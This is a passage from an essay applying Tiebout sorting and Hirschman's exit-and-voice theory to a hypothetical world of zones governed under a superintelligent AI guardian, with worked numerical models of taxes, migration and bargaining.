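Suppose houses in Orchard rent for $10,000 a year. The assembly adds a yearly tax of $500 per house and spends the money on its own members. Tenants start to leave, and landlords cut rents to keep their houses full. If the land has no other use, rents fall to $9,500. Tenants then pay $10,000 in total, as before, and have no further reason to leave. The assembly still collects the tax, and the landlords bear all of it. A family that owns its house cannot escape the tax by selling, because buyers know about it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent tax of $500 a year lowers the price by $10,000, and the family loses that money whether it stays or leaves.

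The right to leave protects only what people can take with them. Epple and Zelenitz concluded that Tiebout's model needs politics, because property owners need some way to remove an assembly that taxes them for its own benefit.

J. Vernon Henderson replied in 1985 that their model holds the number of communities fixed. If new communities can form and boundaries can shift, landlords on Orchard's edge could transfer their land to Harbour, or a developer could open a rival zone next door. Orchard would lose land as well as people, and competition could drive its profit to zero. The reply is correct as theory, but Epple and Nechyba doubt that real boundaries or the supply of new jurisdictions are ever so flexible. Under a guardian, the answer would depend on who may change the boundaries. If landlords need the guardian's permission to leave Orchard with their land, the common rule on boundaries,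 on which they have no vote, determines how much Orchard's assembly can take from them.

Even honest governments can do badly if they raise money through property taxes. A household that buys a small house in an expensive district pays little tax and uses the same schools as its neighbours. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2011) found that poorer households crowd into richer communities for this reason, and that a single central government is often more efficient than many local ones. Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, answers that towns can prevent the crowding with zoning (local limits on what people may build). A minimum house size, for example, raises the price of moving in. Zoning makes the sorting of households between towns more efficient, but it also means that someone who is free to leave Abbey may be unable to afford a home in Orchard.

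### What happens when people can move

Wallace Oates found the first good evidence for Tiebout's idea in 1969. He reasoned that if families shop around for communities, they will pay more for a house where the schools are good and less for one where the taxes are high. He compared 53 towns in northern New Jersey, allowing for differences such as the size and age of their houses and their distance from Manhattan, and found both effects. Many later studies have found them too.

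Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar objected in 1974 that the same prices counted against Tiebout. If buyers will pay a premium to live in a well-run town, somebody could profit by setting up another town like it, and enough new towns would make the premium disappear. Nechyba, in Ingram and Hong, thinks both sides were right. The premium shows that people do choose between communities, and its persistence shows that the supply of good ones does not keep up with demand. In the three-zone example, each family gains $2,000 a year by living in Orchard instead of Abbey. If Orchard has too few houses for the families who want them, they will bid up the rents until most of that gain goes to the landowners.

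Evidence on whether competition disciplines governments is more mixed. Caroline Hoxby found in 2000 that American cities with more competition between school districts had better schools at lower cost, though Jesse Rothstein disputed her results. In *Tiebout Was Wrong, but Why?*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that local governments in the United States handle their main functions, education, housing regulation and law enforcement, very badly, even though people have thousands of them to choose from. He argues that competition between non-profit organisations is far weaker than competition between firms, since a mayor who attracts a thousand new residents doesn't receive a share of the proceeds.

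Homeowners do, however, because the value of their houses depends on what outsiders think of the town. Fischel describes them as voters who think carefully about how local policy will affect their property in the long term. If so, movers discipline American suburbs partly through elections, because their interest in a town raises or lowers its house prices and the residents vote accordingly. Orchard could work like this. Abbey has no elections, so its homeowners might be unable to do anything if their houses lost value. Harbour's company owns the land, so it would bear the loss itself.

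There is also evidence that voters learn from other places without moving. Timothy Besley and Anne Case proposed that people who cannot easily judge their own government will compare its taxes with those of its neighbours. A tax rise that the neighbours have not matched then looks like waste or incompetence, and the politicians responsible should lose votes at the next election. Epple and Nechyba report that Besley and Case found evidence of this, and that local tax rates tend to follow those of neighbouring areas. This is an example of Buchanan's virtual exit, but it again depends on having an election.

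All of these mechanisms require some people to know what is on offer, and surveys have repeatedly found that residents know little about local taxes and services. Paul Teske and colleagues replied in *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* (1992) that a few well-informed customers are enough to make a market work, just as a few careful shoppers keep a supermarket's prices down for everyone. Using a survey of more than 500 households, they argued that a minority of informed movers could have the same effect on local government. This makes Tiebout's second assumption much less demanding, but it helps the uninformed only if they want the same things as the informed. If the informed movers are mostly prosperous parents, for example, towns will compete to offer what those parents want.

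People who choose may also be poorly informed about what they are choosing. Fischel summarises a study by Jack Buckley and Mark Schneider of parents in Washington, DC, some of whom had recently picked a charter school, a publicly funded school that operates outside the ordinary district system. The parents who had picked one held more mistaken beliefs about their school's quality than the parents who had not, whereas Somin's argument predicts that they would hold fewer. But Fischel points out that house prices follow differences between school districts quite accurately, so some people must be paying attention to those differences.

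A more direct test is to see whether people move when a place changes. Spencer Banzhaf and Randall Walsh did this in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?* (2008). They divided the cities of California into circular neighbourhoods half a mile wide, and compared how each one's population changed between 1990 and 2000 with changes in its exposure to toxic air emissions. Neighbourhoods gained people where the air improved and lost them where it got worse. This is good evidence that people respond to the quality of a place, but weaker evidence that they respond to governments, because the neighbourhoods did not have governments of their own.

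The finding hardest to reconcile with Tiebout's theory comes from Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf's *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (2003). They reasoned that if people choose homes mainly for local taxes and services, communities should have grown less alike as moving became cheaper, because more people could reach the place that suited them. They studied all American counties from 1850 to 1990, and samples of municipalities from 1870. The cost of moving fell enormously over this time, but communities became more alike, both in their policies and in the characteristics of residents that indicate which policies they would want. People may still have sorted by policy, but other factors had a stronger effect on where they lived.

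When the US Census Bureau asks Americans why they moved, most cite work, family or housing. Local policy can still matter, because a family that has to move for a job also has to choose a town. Fischel observes that once people have decided to move, asking about the schools takes little extra effort. This partly answers Alexander's worry that nobody would use exit rights. A zone may gain or lose residents because of its laws even if nobody has ever left home because of a law.

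People also care a great deal about who their neighbours will be. Patrick Bayer, Hanming Fang and Robert McMillan found few neighbourhoods in American cities that were both mostly Black and well supplied with good schools and safe streets. Black families who wanted those services usually had to live among mostly white neighbours, but some did not want to and discrimination prevented others from doing so. Nechyba, in Ingram and Hong, reports Bayer, Fang and McMillan's estimate that racial sorting accounts for half of the observed differences in access to such amenities. Many people who seem to be choosing a school are also choosing a neighbourhood for the other parents who live there. In separate work, Bayer, Fernando Ferreira and McMillan found that a better school raises house prices only modestly at first, but that the effect grows two or three times larger as richer families arrive and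 attract others like them.

### What would change in a rich world run by AI

Several of Tiebout's assumptions would become more realistic under a capable guardian, especially his assumption that people live on dividends and so can ignore jobs when choosing where to live. In his reply to Thierer, Somin stresses that most people still have to live near their work, and that a programmer can be far more productive in Silicon Valley than in Mississippi. If machines did nearly all the work and people lived on a share of the proceeds, everyone would have something like the dividend income Tiebout imagined. Whether they could keep it when they moved would depend on who paid it.

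Moving itself could be very easy. Machines could build a house in Orchard like the one the brewer left in Abbey and carry her belongings there overnight. People should also have better information, because an honest AI adviser could read the laws of every zone and tell a family what each would mean for them. Nobody would then have to rely on a few careful shoppers. The adviser could also help with the music lovers' problem by finding everyone who would move if the others did and arranging for them to go together. But people would be relying on the adviser's honesty, and one supplied by the zone they live in may overemphasize the drawbacks of other zones.

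There could be many more zones, too, particularly if machines could build on land that is now desert or sea. More zones would help with the problem that Epple and Zelenitz identified, provided that people were allowed to set them up there, which has proved difficult. Some services could also be run as clubs whose members live anywhere. In simulations that Nechyba describes in Ingram and Hong, allowing private schools that admit children from anywhere halved the segregation of neighbourhoods by income, because families no longer had to buy a house to choose a school. AI tutors and doctors could likewise serve people in any zone.

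More zones would still not give everyone exactly the rules they want, because a person who moves has to accept all of a zone's laws together. Twenty yes-or-no issues can be combined in more than a million ways. If each combination had its own zone and the world's 8 billion people were spread evenly over them, each zone would have about 7,600 residents. With 30 issues there would be over a billion zones, with fewer than eight people in each. Most people would settle for something close to their ideal. The brewer may find a zone that allows beer and closes its shops on holy days, but not one that also has the rules she wants on schools, noise and inheritance and enough people to keep a brewery in business.

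A guardian could build a second beach as good as the first, but it could not manufacture neighbours. The brewer's mother lives in Abbey and intends to stay there. Fast transport would make visits easy if Abbey admits people who have left, but it would not let the brewer bring up her children among the families she grew up with. Fischel reports Oates's warning that Tiebout's conclusions may not extend from neighbouring suburbs to whole countries, where culture and family keep people from moving. Zones built around different religions and ways of life would be more like countries than suburbs.

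Advanced technology might make spillovers between zones worse. Tiebout's examples were mild: a town that sprays its elms protects the trees next door, and poor policing in one town can add to crime in the next. Even so, he thought that some form of integration might be needed where such effects were large enough, and he pointed to the state police and the FBI. A small zone with advanced technology could do its neighbours much more damage, for example by letting an engineered microbe escape or by building a dangerous machine. Each new danger of this kind is a reason to move another subject from the zones' local laws to the common rules. Once a subject has moved, the brewer will find the same rules on it in every zone.

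## Can moving between zones change the rules that hold in all of them?

A rule that is the same in every zone doesn't affect which zone is the best place to live, so people's moves don't reveal what they think of it. A small hypothetical model shows when this conclusion holds and when it fails.

### Why a common rule moves nobody

Suppose a person values living in zone *j* at *v(j)* + *f*. The first term, *v(j)*, is what she gets from that zone in particular, including its local laws, taxes and neighbours. The second, *f*, is what the common rules are worth to her, and it is negative if she would be better off without them. She lives wherever the total is highest. To compare Harbour with Orchard, she subtracts one total from the other:

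(*v*(Harbour) + *f*) − (*v*(Orchard) + *f*) = *v*(Harbour) − *v*(Orchard)

The common rules cancel out when a resident compares zones. The table shows this for the brewer, in thousands of dollars a year. At first she values the common rules at *f* = 10, mostly because they keep the peace. Then the guardian decides that the ban on rival superintelligences also covers the medical software that manages her heart condition, and *f* falls to −15.

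| | Abbey | Orchard | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the zone itself, *v(j)* | 20 | 26 | 30 |
| Total when *f* = 10 | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| Total when *f* = −15 | 5 | 11 | 15 |

The ruling leaves the brewer $25,000 a year worse off, but she stays in Harbour because it still beats Orchard by 4, as it did before. If Harbour's company had instead raised her rent by $5,000, a fifth of that loss, *v*(Harbour) would have dropped to 25 and she would have left for Orchard.

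The model does not require people to agree about the common rules. The engineer might put *f* at −40 and a member of Abbey's council at 50, but as long as each person's own *f* is the same in every zone, neither has a reason to move because of it. Cheaper travel or more zones would not change this. With a thousand zones to choose from, the brewer might find one worth 45 to her instead of 30, but she would still lose 25 when the guardian extended the ban. Tiebout sorting and Somin's well-informed foot voting can improve only the first term.

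Statisticians who infer people's preferences from their choices face the same problem. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, explains that adding a constant to the value of every option leaves the choice unchanged, so the data can reveal only differences in value between options. Computer scientists meet the problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats two sets of goals as equivalent if they would produce the same behaviour in every possible environment, and finds that adding the same reward to every state always gives an equivalent set. The paper calls this addition "background" reward, which the agent receives whatever it does.

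This result means that even a very clever guardian could not deduce the value of its rules from people's movements. It could redraw every border, open new zones and record each move for a century without learning whether the brewer's *f* is 10 or −15. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem, which the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002, showing that an observer of people's choices over time cannot fully determine their values, however rich the data are.

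Hirschman reached a related conclusion without a model. He thought people could leave a private good completely but could often leave a public good only partly. Parents who move their child to a private school no longer use the public one, yet they still live among people it has educated, well or badly. He pointed out that public goods can also be public evils, and that nobody can stop consuming those without leaving the community that produces them. He wrote that the American pioneers had made true exits, because they soon stopped caring what happened in the places they had left. The brewer's move out of Abbey could be a true exit from its law on alcohol, but no move between zones is a true exit from a rule that all the zones share.

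People may not realise that the common rules are causing their trouble. Hirschman wrote that leaving the United States was "peculiarly unthinkable" to most of its citizens, and that some who were unhappy there therefore assumed the country could not be at fault and blamed themselves. Residents of a framework who were equally sure of the common rules might blame their zones. They would move from one zone to the next and be equally disappointed in each, and an observer might conclude that the zones were badly run.

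Somin accepts this limit on foot voting. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he writes that people cannot vote with their feet against uniform federal policies unless they leave the country, which usually costs far more than moving to another state. He gives an example in *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet*. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that Congress could ban the possession of marijuana that had never crossed a state line or been sold. Californians who grew it at home for medical use, as their state's law allowed, could not have escaped the federal ban by moving to Oregon.

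### When a common rule does make people move

The argument fails if a rule has the same wording everywhere but different effects. Suppose a family values Orchard at 40, Harbour at 35 and Abbey at 30. The ban on medical software lowers those values by 12 in Orchard, where the public hospitals depend on it, by 4 in Harbour, and by 2 in Abbey, where the clergy never trusted it. The totals are now 28, 31 and 28, so the family moves from Orchard to Harbour. Orchard's assembly may respond by cutting taxes or dismissing the head of the hospital, although the guardian's ban drove the family out. Harbour has gained a family and may come to like the ban.

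A common tax can have a similar effect even if everybody pays the same amount. If the guardian charges every household $5,000 a year, some families in Orchard may no longer be able to afford Orchard's own taxes and will move to Harbour, which is cheaper. The assembly will see this as a complaint about Orchard's taxes. In the model's terms, *f* has changed how much money people have to spend on *v*, so the two can no longer be added.

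Movement can reveal more about a common rule if the guardian lets zones vary it, as Nozick suggested parts of a country might do with their frameworks. Suppose Harbour may allow medical software while Abbey and Orchard keep the broad ban. The rule itself now gives the brewer and others like her a reason to prefer Harbour, and the council and assembly can see that they are losing residents over the ban. But a zone can safely vary a rule only if the consequences stay inside that zone, and such a rule arguably didn't need to be common.

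For other rules, the experiment gives the wrong result. Suppose a zone that permits a risky kind of machine gains $5,000 a year for each resident, but creates dangers that cost every person in all three zones $2,000 a year. If Harbour alone permits the machines, each of its residents gains a net $3,000 and everyone else loses $2,000. People will move to Harbour to get the benefit, since they bear the cost wherever they live, and this migration will make the machines look like a success. Orchard and Abbey then have the same reason to permit them. Once all three zones do, each person gains $5,000, loses $6,000, and is $1,000 a year worse off than if no zone had permitted the machines.

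External exit makes *f* affect the choice again. Suppose a settlement beyond the guardian's reach is worth 20 to the brewer. While *f* is 10, Harbour is worth 40 to her and she stays. When *f* falls to −15, Harbour is worth only 15 and she leaves the framework. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes the same effect in machine learning. Adding a constant to the reward at each step cannot change which path is best if all paths have the same length, but it can if some paths end sooner, because an agent that loses a little at every step may do better to finish early.

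The protection this gives depends on conditions outside. If the brewer can move to a settlement worth 20 to her, she will leave once *f* drops below −10. If she can only move to a bare rock worth −100 to her, she will stay until *f* drops below −130. A guardian that covered the whole Earth but let people go to Mars would therefore give most people only a little protection.

Somin argues that international migration brings far larger gains than moves within a country, because national governments differ much more in quality than American states do. He cites estimates that free migration would roughly double the world's output. A worldwide framework with free movement could deliver much of that gain, since people who now need a visa to escape a bad government could just change zones. It would also turn the most powerful kind of external exit into an internal one. Emigrants, who can now escape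 everything their national government does, would be able to escape only what the guardian had left to the zones.

A well-meaning guardian could still use movement as a kind of survey. If thousands of families leave Orchard in the month after the ruling on medical software, and nothing else has changed, the cause is fairly clear. But the departures show only that the ruling is worse for these families in Orchard than elsewhere. The family in the example loses 12 in Orchard, 4 in Harbour and 2 in Abbey. It would make the same move if it lost nothing in Orchard and gained 8 in Harbour and 10 in Abbey. So the guardian could not tell from movement alone whether the ruling harms the family in every zone or in none.

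A superintelligence could find out by asking people, and would presumably be good at interpreting the answers. But then it would be learning from what residents say, which is voice. Nothing would force it to act on what it learned, either. Orchard's assembly loses taxpayers when families leave for Harbour, whereas the guardian still protects as many people as before.

### How local rules become common

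So far the common rules have been a fixed list, but zone governments may have reasons to add to it. Suppose all three governments want to collect an extra $1,000 from every household and spend it on themselves. If Orchard does this alone, some households will leave. If all three do it together, the tax becomes part of *f*. Each zone is $1,000 worse for every household, but nobody moves because the differences between zones are unchanged.

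Each zone would be tempted to cheat on the agreement. Harbour could attract residents by quietly dropping the extra tax, and it would collapse. Private firms that conspire to fix prices have the same problem. Benson notes in *Interstate Tax Competition, Incentives to Collude, and Federal Influences* that successful cartels are rare because the members have to organise themselves and then police each other, and that groups of firms have often turned to government for help.

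Brennan and Buchanan, in *The Power to Tax* (1980), applied this reasoning to governments that want only to enrich themselves. In a federation, the lower-level governments would constantly look for ways to compete less with each other, and an obvious way would be a uniform tax system. The central government would enforce it in return for a share of the money, and would cut grants to any state that taxed its residents too lightly.

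Brennan and Buchanan also predicted how the states would divide the money. States with sunny beaches or oil would demand a larger share per resident, because people have other reasons to live there and so these states can tax heavily even under competition. Small states would also get more per resident, because any state can wreck the cartel by undercutting it, and the payment needed to keep a state in does not depend much on its size. They thought these predictions could be tested, and pointed out that in most federations almost all transfers between governments pass through the centre, as one would expect if the centre is running a cartel. This is weak evidence, because a national government that simply wanted to help poor regions would also send the money itself.

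A guardian has no obvious use for a share of the taxes, so nobody could bribe it this way. But the zones might persuade it to set a minimum tax by telling it, sincerely, that competition was forcing them to close clinics. The tax that Alexander's UniGov levies on departing parents already does something similar.

The zones could also be right. Brennan and Buchanan themselves describe a case where competition goes badly wrong. Suppose a public good benefits everybody in the country, wherever they live, and moving costs nothing. Any state that taxes its residents to pay for the good will lose them all to states that don't, where they can enjoy the good for free. So no state provides it, even if everyone would gladly have paid. They add that this loss may still be smaller than the waste of a central government with the power to tax.

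Agrawal (2024), in *Limits to Competition*, likewise starts from the possibility that tax competition is inefficient and compares ways of limiting it. In Agrawal's model, an agreement among only some jurisdictions raises the most revenue, and a minimum tax rate raises more than making all rates the same. This is encouraging for foot voters, because partial agreements and minimum rates both leave some differences between places for people to choose from. But raising more revenue is better for residents only if their governments spend it well, which Brennan and Buchanan would not expect.

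Movement between zones will not settle which side is right about a particular tax. A minimum tax applies in every zone, so it gives no one a reason to move from one to another, whether it saves the clinics or pays for the assembly's banquets.

Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted a constitution to allow local governments fairly broad powers to tax, since residents can leave, but to limit the central government to narrow ones, such as taxes on a few specific goods. They acknowledged that real federations tend to do the reverse. According to Somin's Cato essay, US federal spending was 21 percent of national income in 2019, and federal rules now reach almost every major part of life, including how much water a toilet may use.

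### Who decides what is common?

A defender of the framework could accept all of this and say it does little harm. If the guardian keeps to the three original rules, most people will value them highly and have few complaints. The brewer lost $25,000 a year because the guardian stretched a rule, and the remedy is to prevent that. Everything people seriously disagree about would be left to the zones, where moving works.

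Somin's position is close to this. He accepts that some problems, such as national defence and climate change, are too large for states or cities to handle. But he points out that Denmark, Switzerland and New Zealand run their own health care, education and pensions, and many American states are at least as large. So only a few subjects may need common rules.

Some common rules also make moving possible. California once made it a crime to bring a poor nonresident into the state, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in 1941. The people it kept out could not have solved their problem by moving, because the law prevented the move. A uniform rule that stops zones from locking people in or out can therefore give residents more choice, even though they cannot opt out of it.

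This is the best reply to the argument, and it works as long as the list stays short. But somebody has to decide what is on the list and what each item means. When people in Abbey talk about leaving, the council does not lock them up, but their neighbours stop speaking to them, their customers go elsewhere, and preachers tell their parents from the pulpit that they have failed. If the guardian counts this as preventing exit, it will have to regulate friendships and sermons. If it treats this as Abbey's own business, some residents will have a right to leave that they never dare to use. Abbey can't be the one to decide, because any zone that wanted to keep its people could then declare its methods harmless. The guardian has to decide, and its decision will apply in Orchard and Harbour too.

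*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes the line between preventing domination and imposing values as contested, citing religious education, family practices and the ways communities punish their members. Advanced technology adds harder cases, and the survey points out that someone could engineer digital minds that never want to leave, however badly their lives are going. A guardian that protected only the right to leave would find nothing wrong, since these minds would never ask to go. To make the right meaningful for them, the guardian would have to control what kinds of minds people may create, which would extend the rule about leaving to the design of minds without changing its wording.

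The survey calls the guarantor that nobody can leave a "non-exitable enforcement layer". It has to be able to overrule every zone, so no zone can be allowed to withdraw from it. If Abbey could secede whenever it disliked a ruling, it could secede and then close its gates. According to the survey, this objection is probably not fatal, since liberal states already work this way, but it is more serious when the framework has to restrain beings of vastly different abilities.

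The reasoning applies more strongly to zones than to people. Letting the brewer leave the whole framework would not trap anyone she left behind in Abbey, so a guardian could keep every zone in the framework and still let individuals go. The engineer is a harder case because he wants to leave in order to build a superintelligence, and a rival built on Mars might be as dangerous as one built in Harbour. The ban on building one is the common rule he most objects to, and also the one from which it would be most dangerous to release him. The guardian could let him go and keep the ban in force wherever he went, but then he would not really have left the framework.

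The list of common rules could also be wrong, even if it is short. According to the survey, a framework that preserves everyone's options may itself have to be permanent or very hard to change. The survey suggests constitutions as a model because people can amend them with enough agreement, but it concedes that a rule is permanent in practice if changing it is hard enough. A mistake in the common rules could then last for generations, however freely people moved between zones.

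Somin's own remedy for an expanding central government is to have judges enforce the constitutional limits on Congress, so that more questions stay with the states and people can choose between the states' answers. This relies on courts that are separate from Congress and can overrule it. In the framework, the guardian both interprets and enforces the common rules. When it decides that medical software counts as a rival superintelligence, the brewer has no judge to appeal to unless the designers created one and built the guardian to obey it.

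## Does being able to leave make people's voice stronger or weaker?

The brewer has no judge to hear her case against the guardian, but she can still complain. How much a complaint achieves may depend on what else the person complaining could do. A shopkeeper listens more to a customer who might go elsewhere than to one who can't, but no longer hears from customers who have left.

### Losing the people who complain

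Hirschman traced the idea for *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* to a puzzle he met in Nigeria. The state railways were losing freight to lorries even over long distances, where trains should have had the advantage. Some peanuts, for example, went about 800 miles to port by lorry. Hirschman came to think that competition had reduced the pressure on managers to improve the service, the opposite of what most economists would have expected. The treasury covered the railways' losses, so losing customers did the managers little harm. And the shippers who most wanted a better service had switched to lorries instead of fighting for one.

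A state school can end up in the same position when the parents he worried about leave. Suppose 10 of its 100 families write nearly all the complaint letters and stand for the board. If those ten move to private schools, the head loses a tenth of the pupils and almost all the complaints. A head whose budget depends on enrolment may still worry about the lost pupils, but one with a fixed budget has an easier job.

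Hirschman expected the best critics to leave first because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to give up a product when it gets worse, provided they can afford something better. They are also the people most likely to know what has gone wrong. When the price rises instead, the first to leave are those who cared least about the product.

Hirschman used the term *lazy monopoly* for an organisation whose managers prefer an easy life to growth. A little competition suits them, because the most demanding customers go to rivals and the ones who can't or won't leave remain. Such an organisation may be worse run than a monopoly that nobody can leave, where the critics have to stay.

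Abbey's council could become a lazy monopoly of this kind, depending on why people leave. If the brewer leaves because she disagrees with the ban on alcohol, that isn't a problem, because she has found a place that suits her better and most of the people who stay may like the ban. If she leaves because Abbey's hospital is filthy, the people who stay want a clean hospital as much as she does, but they have lost the person who would have complained.

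### A complaint backed by a threat

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) come close to the opposite conclusion, that nobody listens to people who can't leave. Hirschman mostly treated decline as an accident that managers would want to fix once they knew about it. Clark and colleagues instead assume that a government has deliberately taken something from a citizen, and ask when the government will give it back.

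Say Harbour's company cancels the brewer's rent discount, and call the value of the discount 1. The game has up to three moves:

1. The brewer leaves, complains, or stays and says nothing.
2. If she complains, the company either restores the discount or ignores her.
3. If it ignores her, she either leaves or stays.

The outcome depends on three more numbers. *E* is what leaving is worth to her, compared with staying without the discount. *L* is what the company gains from keeping her as a tenant. *c* is the time, effort or risk that complaining involves for her.

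| Outcome | Brewer gets | Company gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| She stays and says nothing | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| She complains and the company gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
| She complains, is ignored and leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| She complains, is ignored and stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We can solve the game by working backwards from the last move. Suppose *E* is 0.4, *c* is 0.2 and the company depends on her, with *L* at 1.5. If it ignored her complaint, she would get 0.2 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she would leave. The company can predict this. It would keep the discount, worth 1, if it ignored her, but it would keep a tenant worth 1.5 if it gave way, so it gives way. At the first move, then, she can get 0.8 by complaining, 0.4 by leaving or nothing by keeping quiet, so she complains and gets her discount back.

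Now suppose the company has a waiting list, so keeping her is worth only 0.6 to it. She would still leave if it ignored her, but the discount is worth more to the company than keeping her. Complaining would leave her 0.2 worse off and change nothing, so she leaves at once. Clark and colleagues call a government in this position *autonomous*.

If she has nowhere better to go, it makes no difference whether the company depends on her. With *E* at −0.3, she would stay even if it ignored her, and the company would keep the money it saved by removing the discount. She knows this, so she says nothing. She can get the discount back only if she has a real alternative and the company would rather keep her than the money.

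Hirschman's worry appears in the same game when the alternative is very good. If *E* is 0.9, she gets more by leaving at once than the 0.8 she would get by complaining and winning. The company would have given way, but it never hears from her. Clark and colleagues think it is tragic when rich parents pay for a private school although they could have forced a state school to reform.

They also consider a government that can think ahead before taking anything. If it depends on a citizen who could leave, it never takes the benefit, so the citizen has nothing to complain about. Their example is the Wallenberg family, who reportedly controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a resident of Harbour who never complains may be powerful enough to get what she wants without asking,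 or she may have given up.

People with nowhere to go can sometimes bluff by threatening to leave. If the company can't tell which tenants would leave, it may give in to all of them to avoid losing the ones who would. Clark and colleagues find that this uncertainty helps citizens and never helps governments. An AI that accurately predicted who would leave Harbour would remove that advantage, and a company that can rent such an AI has a strong reason to.

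### What rulers need from people

The outcome of the game depends on whether a ruler needs anything from the ruled, and historians of taxation have long argued that parliaments grew out of such needs. Clark and colleagues retell Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien's 1985 account of England. English wealth had once been largely land and crops, which officials could easily count and tax. By the seventeenth century, much more of it belonged to wool producers, merchants and financiers, who could hide or move it. Monarchs needed money for their wars and could no longer simply take it, so they had to take account of what these people wanted.

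Whether a ruler holds back from taxing people who can leave depends on how much he values future revenue. Suppose a merchant earns $100,000 a year and will move his business abroad if the king raises his tax from 20 to 50 percent, but needs a year to do it. The king can collect $50,000 once or $20,000 every year. If he values each year's money at 60 percent of the previous year's, the two are worth the same to him. He will keep the tax low if he is more patient than that, and take the $50,000 if he is less patient, for example because he may soon lose his throne.

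The merchant also has to worry that the king will need him less in future. Clark and colleagues argue that this is one reason for a ruler to accept a parliament, because merchants who expect a promise to lapse will take their money away now, and a parliament makes the promise harder to break. If so, people have the most bargaining power over a guardian before anyone has built it, while its developers still need staff, investors, customers and government permission.

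According to Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed movable wealth in the eighteenth century as a restraint on arbitrary government. The French statesman Turgot expected the same of movable people, writing in 1778 that the ease of escaping to America would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened". But Hirschman also observed that capital flight now makes it harder for governments to introduce needed reforms. Rulers listen to people who can leave and would be missed, whatever those people want. For example, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 treated technically advanced industries well, because skilled people could take their skills elsewhere, but preyed on most of the population.

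Rulers who have income besides taxes can ignore their taxpayers. Clark and colleagues use this to explain the political *resource curse*, the tendency of countries that live on oil or minerals to remain dictatorships. They argue that the curse depends on the share of a government's revenue that comes from resources, and that it harms countries that are not yet democracies. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States all had well-established democratic institutions before the resource money arrived, and kept them.

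Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extended the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). If machines do the work, states and companies will earn their money from machines and lose much of their reason to educate people, pay them or listen to them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published the same year by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, adds that this could happen without a coup or a machine violating its instructions. States have served their citizens partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and each job a machine takes over slightly reduces that need.

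A guardian would be an extreme case. It needs no taxes or labour from the brewer, so *L* is close to zero, and it doesn't even lose her when she changes zones. Its payoffs in the table would be the same whether she leaves or stays. Ignoring her would then always be better for it than giving way, however many zones she could move to.

That conclusion assumes the guardian has nothing to gain from treating her well, but its designers might have built it to care about her. Suppose it values the broad ban on medical software at 1, because it thinks the ban makes everyone safer, and values giving her back her heart software at *a*. It gives way if *a* is greater than 1. The comparison doesn't involve *E* or *L*, so the guardian would respond the same way to someone who had no alternative. A guardian with bad values would ignore complaints about the common rules whether or not people could move.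 In both cases, freedom to move between zones adds nothing to such a complaint.

A caring guardian could also give people a voice against their zones. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) cites Rebecca Scott's research on the end of slavery in Cuba. An 1880 law gave slave owners certain obligations. Instead of running away, many slaves took owners who had broken the law to court, with help from abolitionists, and won their freedom. They were not free to leave when they complained, and they succeeded because someone with power over their owners was willing to hear them. A resident locked up by Abbey's council could get out the same way if the guardian listened.

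Zone governments are different because the guardian decides whether they need their residents. Clark and colleagues point out that foreign aid can make a government depend less on its citizens and more on its donors. If the guardian paid Orchard's assembly a fixed sum every year, the assembly would lose no money when a family left. If it paid the assembly for each resident, or paid the residents and let the assembly tax them, every departure would cost the assembly money. Somin and Buchanan expect movement to discipline governments, but here that would depend on a payment rule that residents can't vote on.

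### Voice as information

Schoppa objects that both this game and an earlier one by Scott Gehlbach treat politics as a conflict in which one side's gain is the other's loss and each side already knows what the other wants. Real governments often don't know how a policy affects people, and they usually share some interests with the people they govern. Even a ruler who only wants to tax peasants for as long as possible doesn't want them to eat their seed corn. Schoppa cites a study of agricultural societies by Ahmed and Stasavage (2020), which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax people could bear, for example because soil quality varied from place to place. Those rulers needed the information, so they made it easier for people to speak.

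Schoppa also argues that having no way out can make people organise. In one of his examples, a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or get it more cheaply elsewhere, so everyone has the same reason to protest, and if a few people start, many others may join them. Ties between neighbours, which form when people stay where they are, also help people organise. Schoppa therefore expects governments to respond when leaving is very easy and when it is impossible, but not in between, where leaving is too hard to be a useful threat yet easy enough to stop people from organising.

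This objection is a good one for human governments but weaker for a guardian, which could measure the soil in every field and would not need a council to report on the harvest. The guardian might still have to ask people what they value, but it could ask each of them separately, without needing them to organise.

### Quieter but better treated

*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) helps to explain why the evidence on exit and voice can seem contradictory, because it distinguishes between how much people speak up and how well their rulers treat them. In the model, rulers and citizens divide something worth 1. If the citizens leave, each side gets only what it can secure alone. Those two amounts add up to less than 1, so there is more to divide if the citizens stay. Rulers offer unorganised citizens just enough to keep them. Citizens who go to the trouble of organising can bargain,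 and the two sides split the extra amount gained by staying together equally.

Suppose the rulers would get 0.2 if everybody left. The table compares citizens who have a poor alternative elsewhere, worth 0.2, with citizens who have a good one, worth 0.6.

| | Poor alternative | Good alternative |
|---|---|---|
| What citizens get without organising | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| What they get by organising, before its cost | 0.5 | 0.7 |
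| What organising adds | 0.3 | 0.1 |

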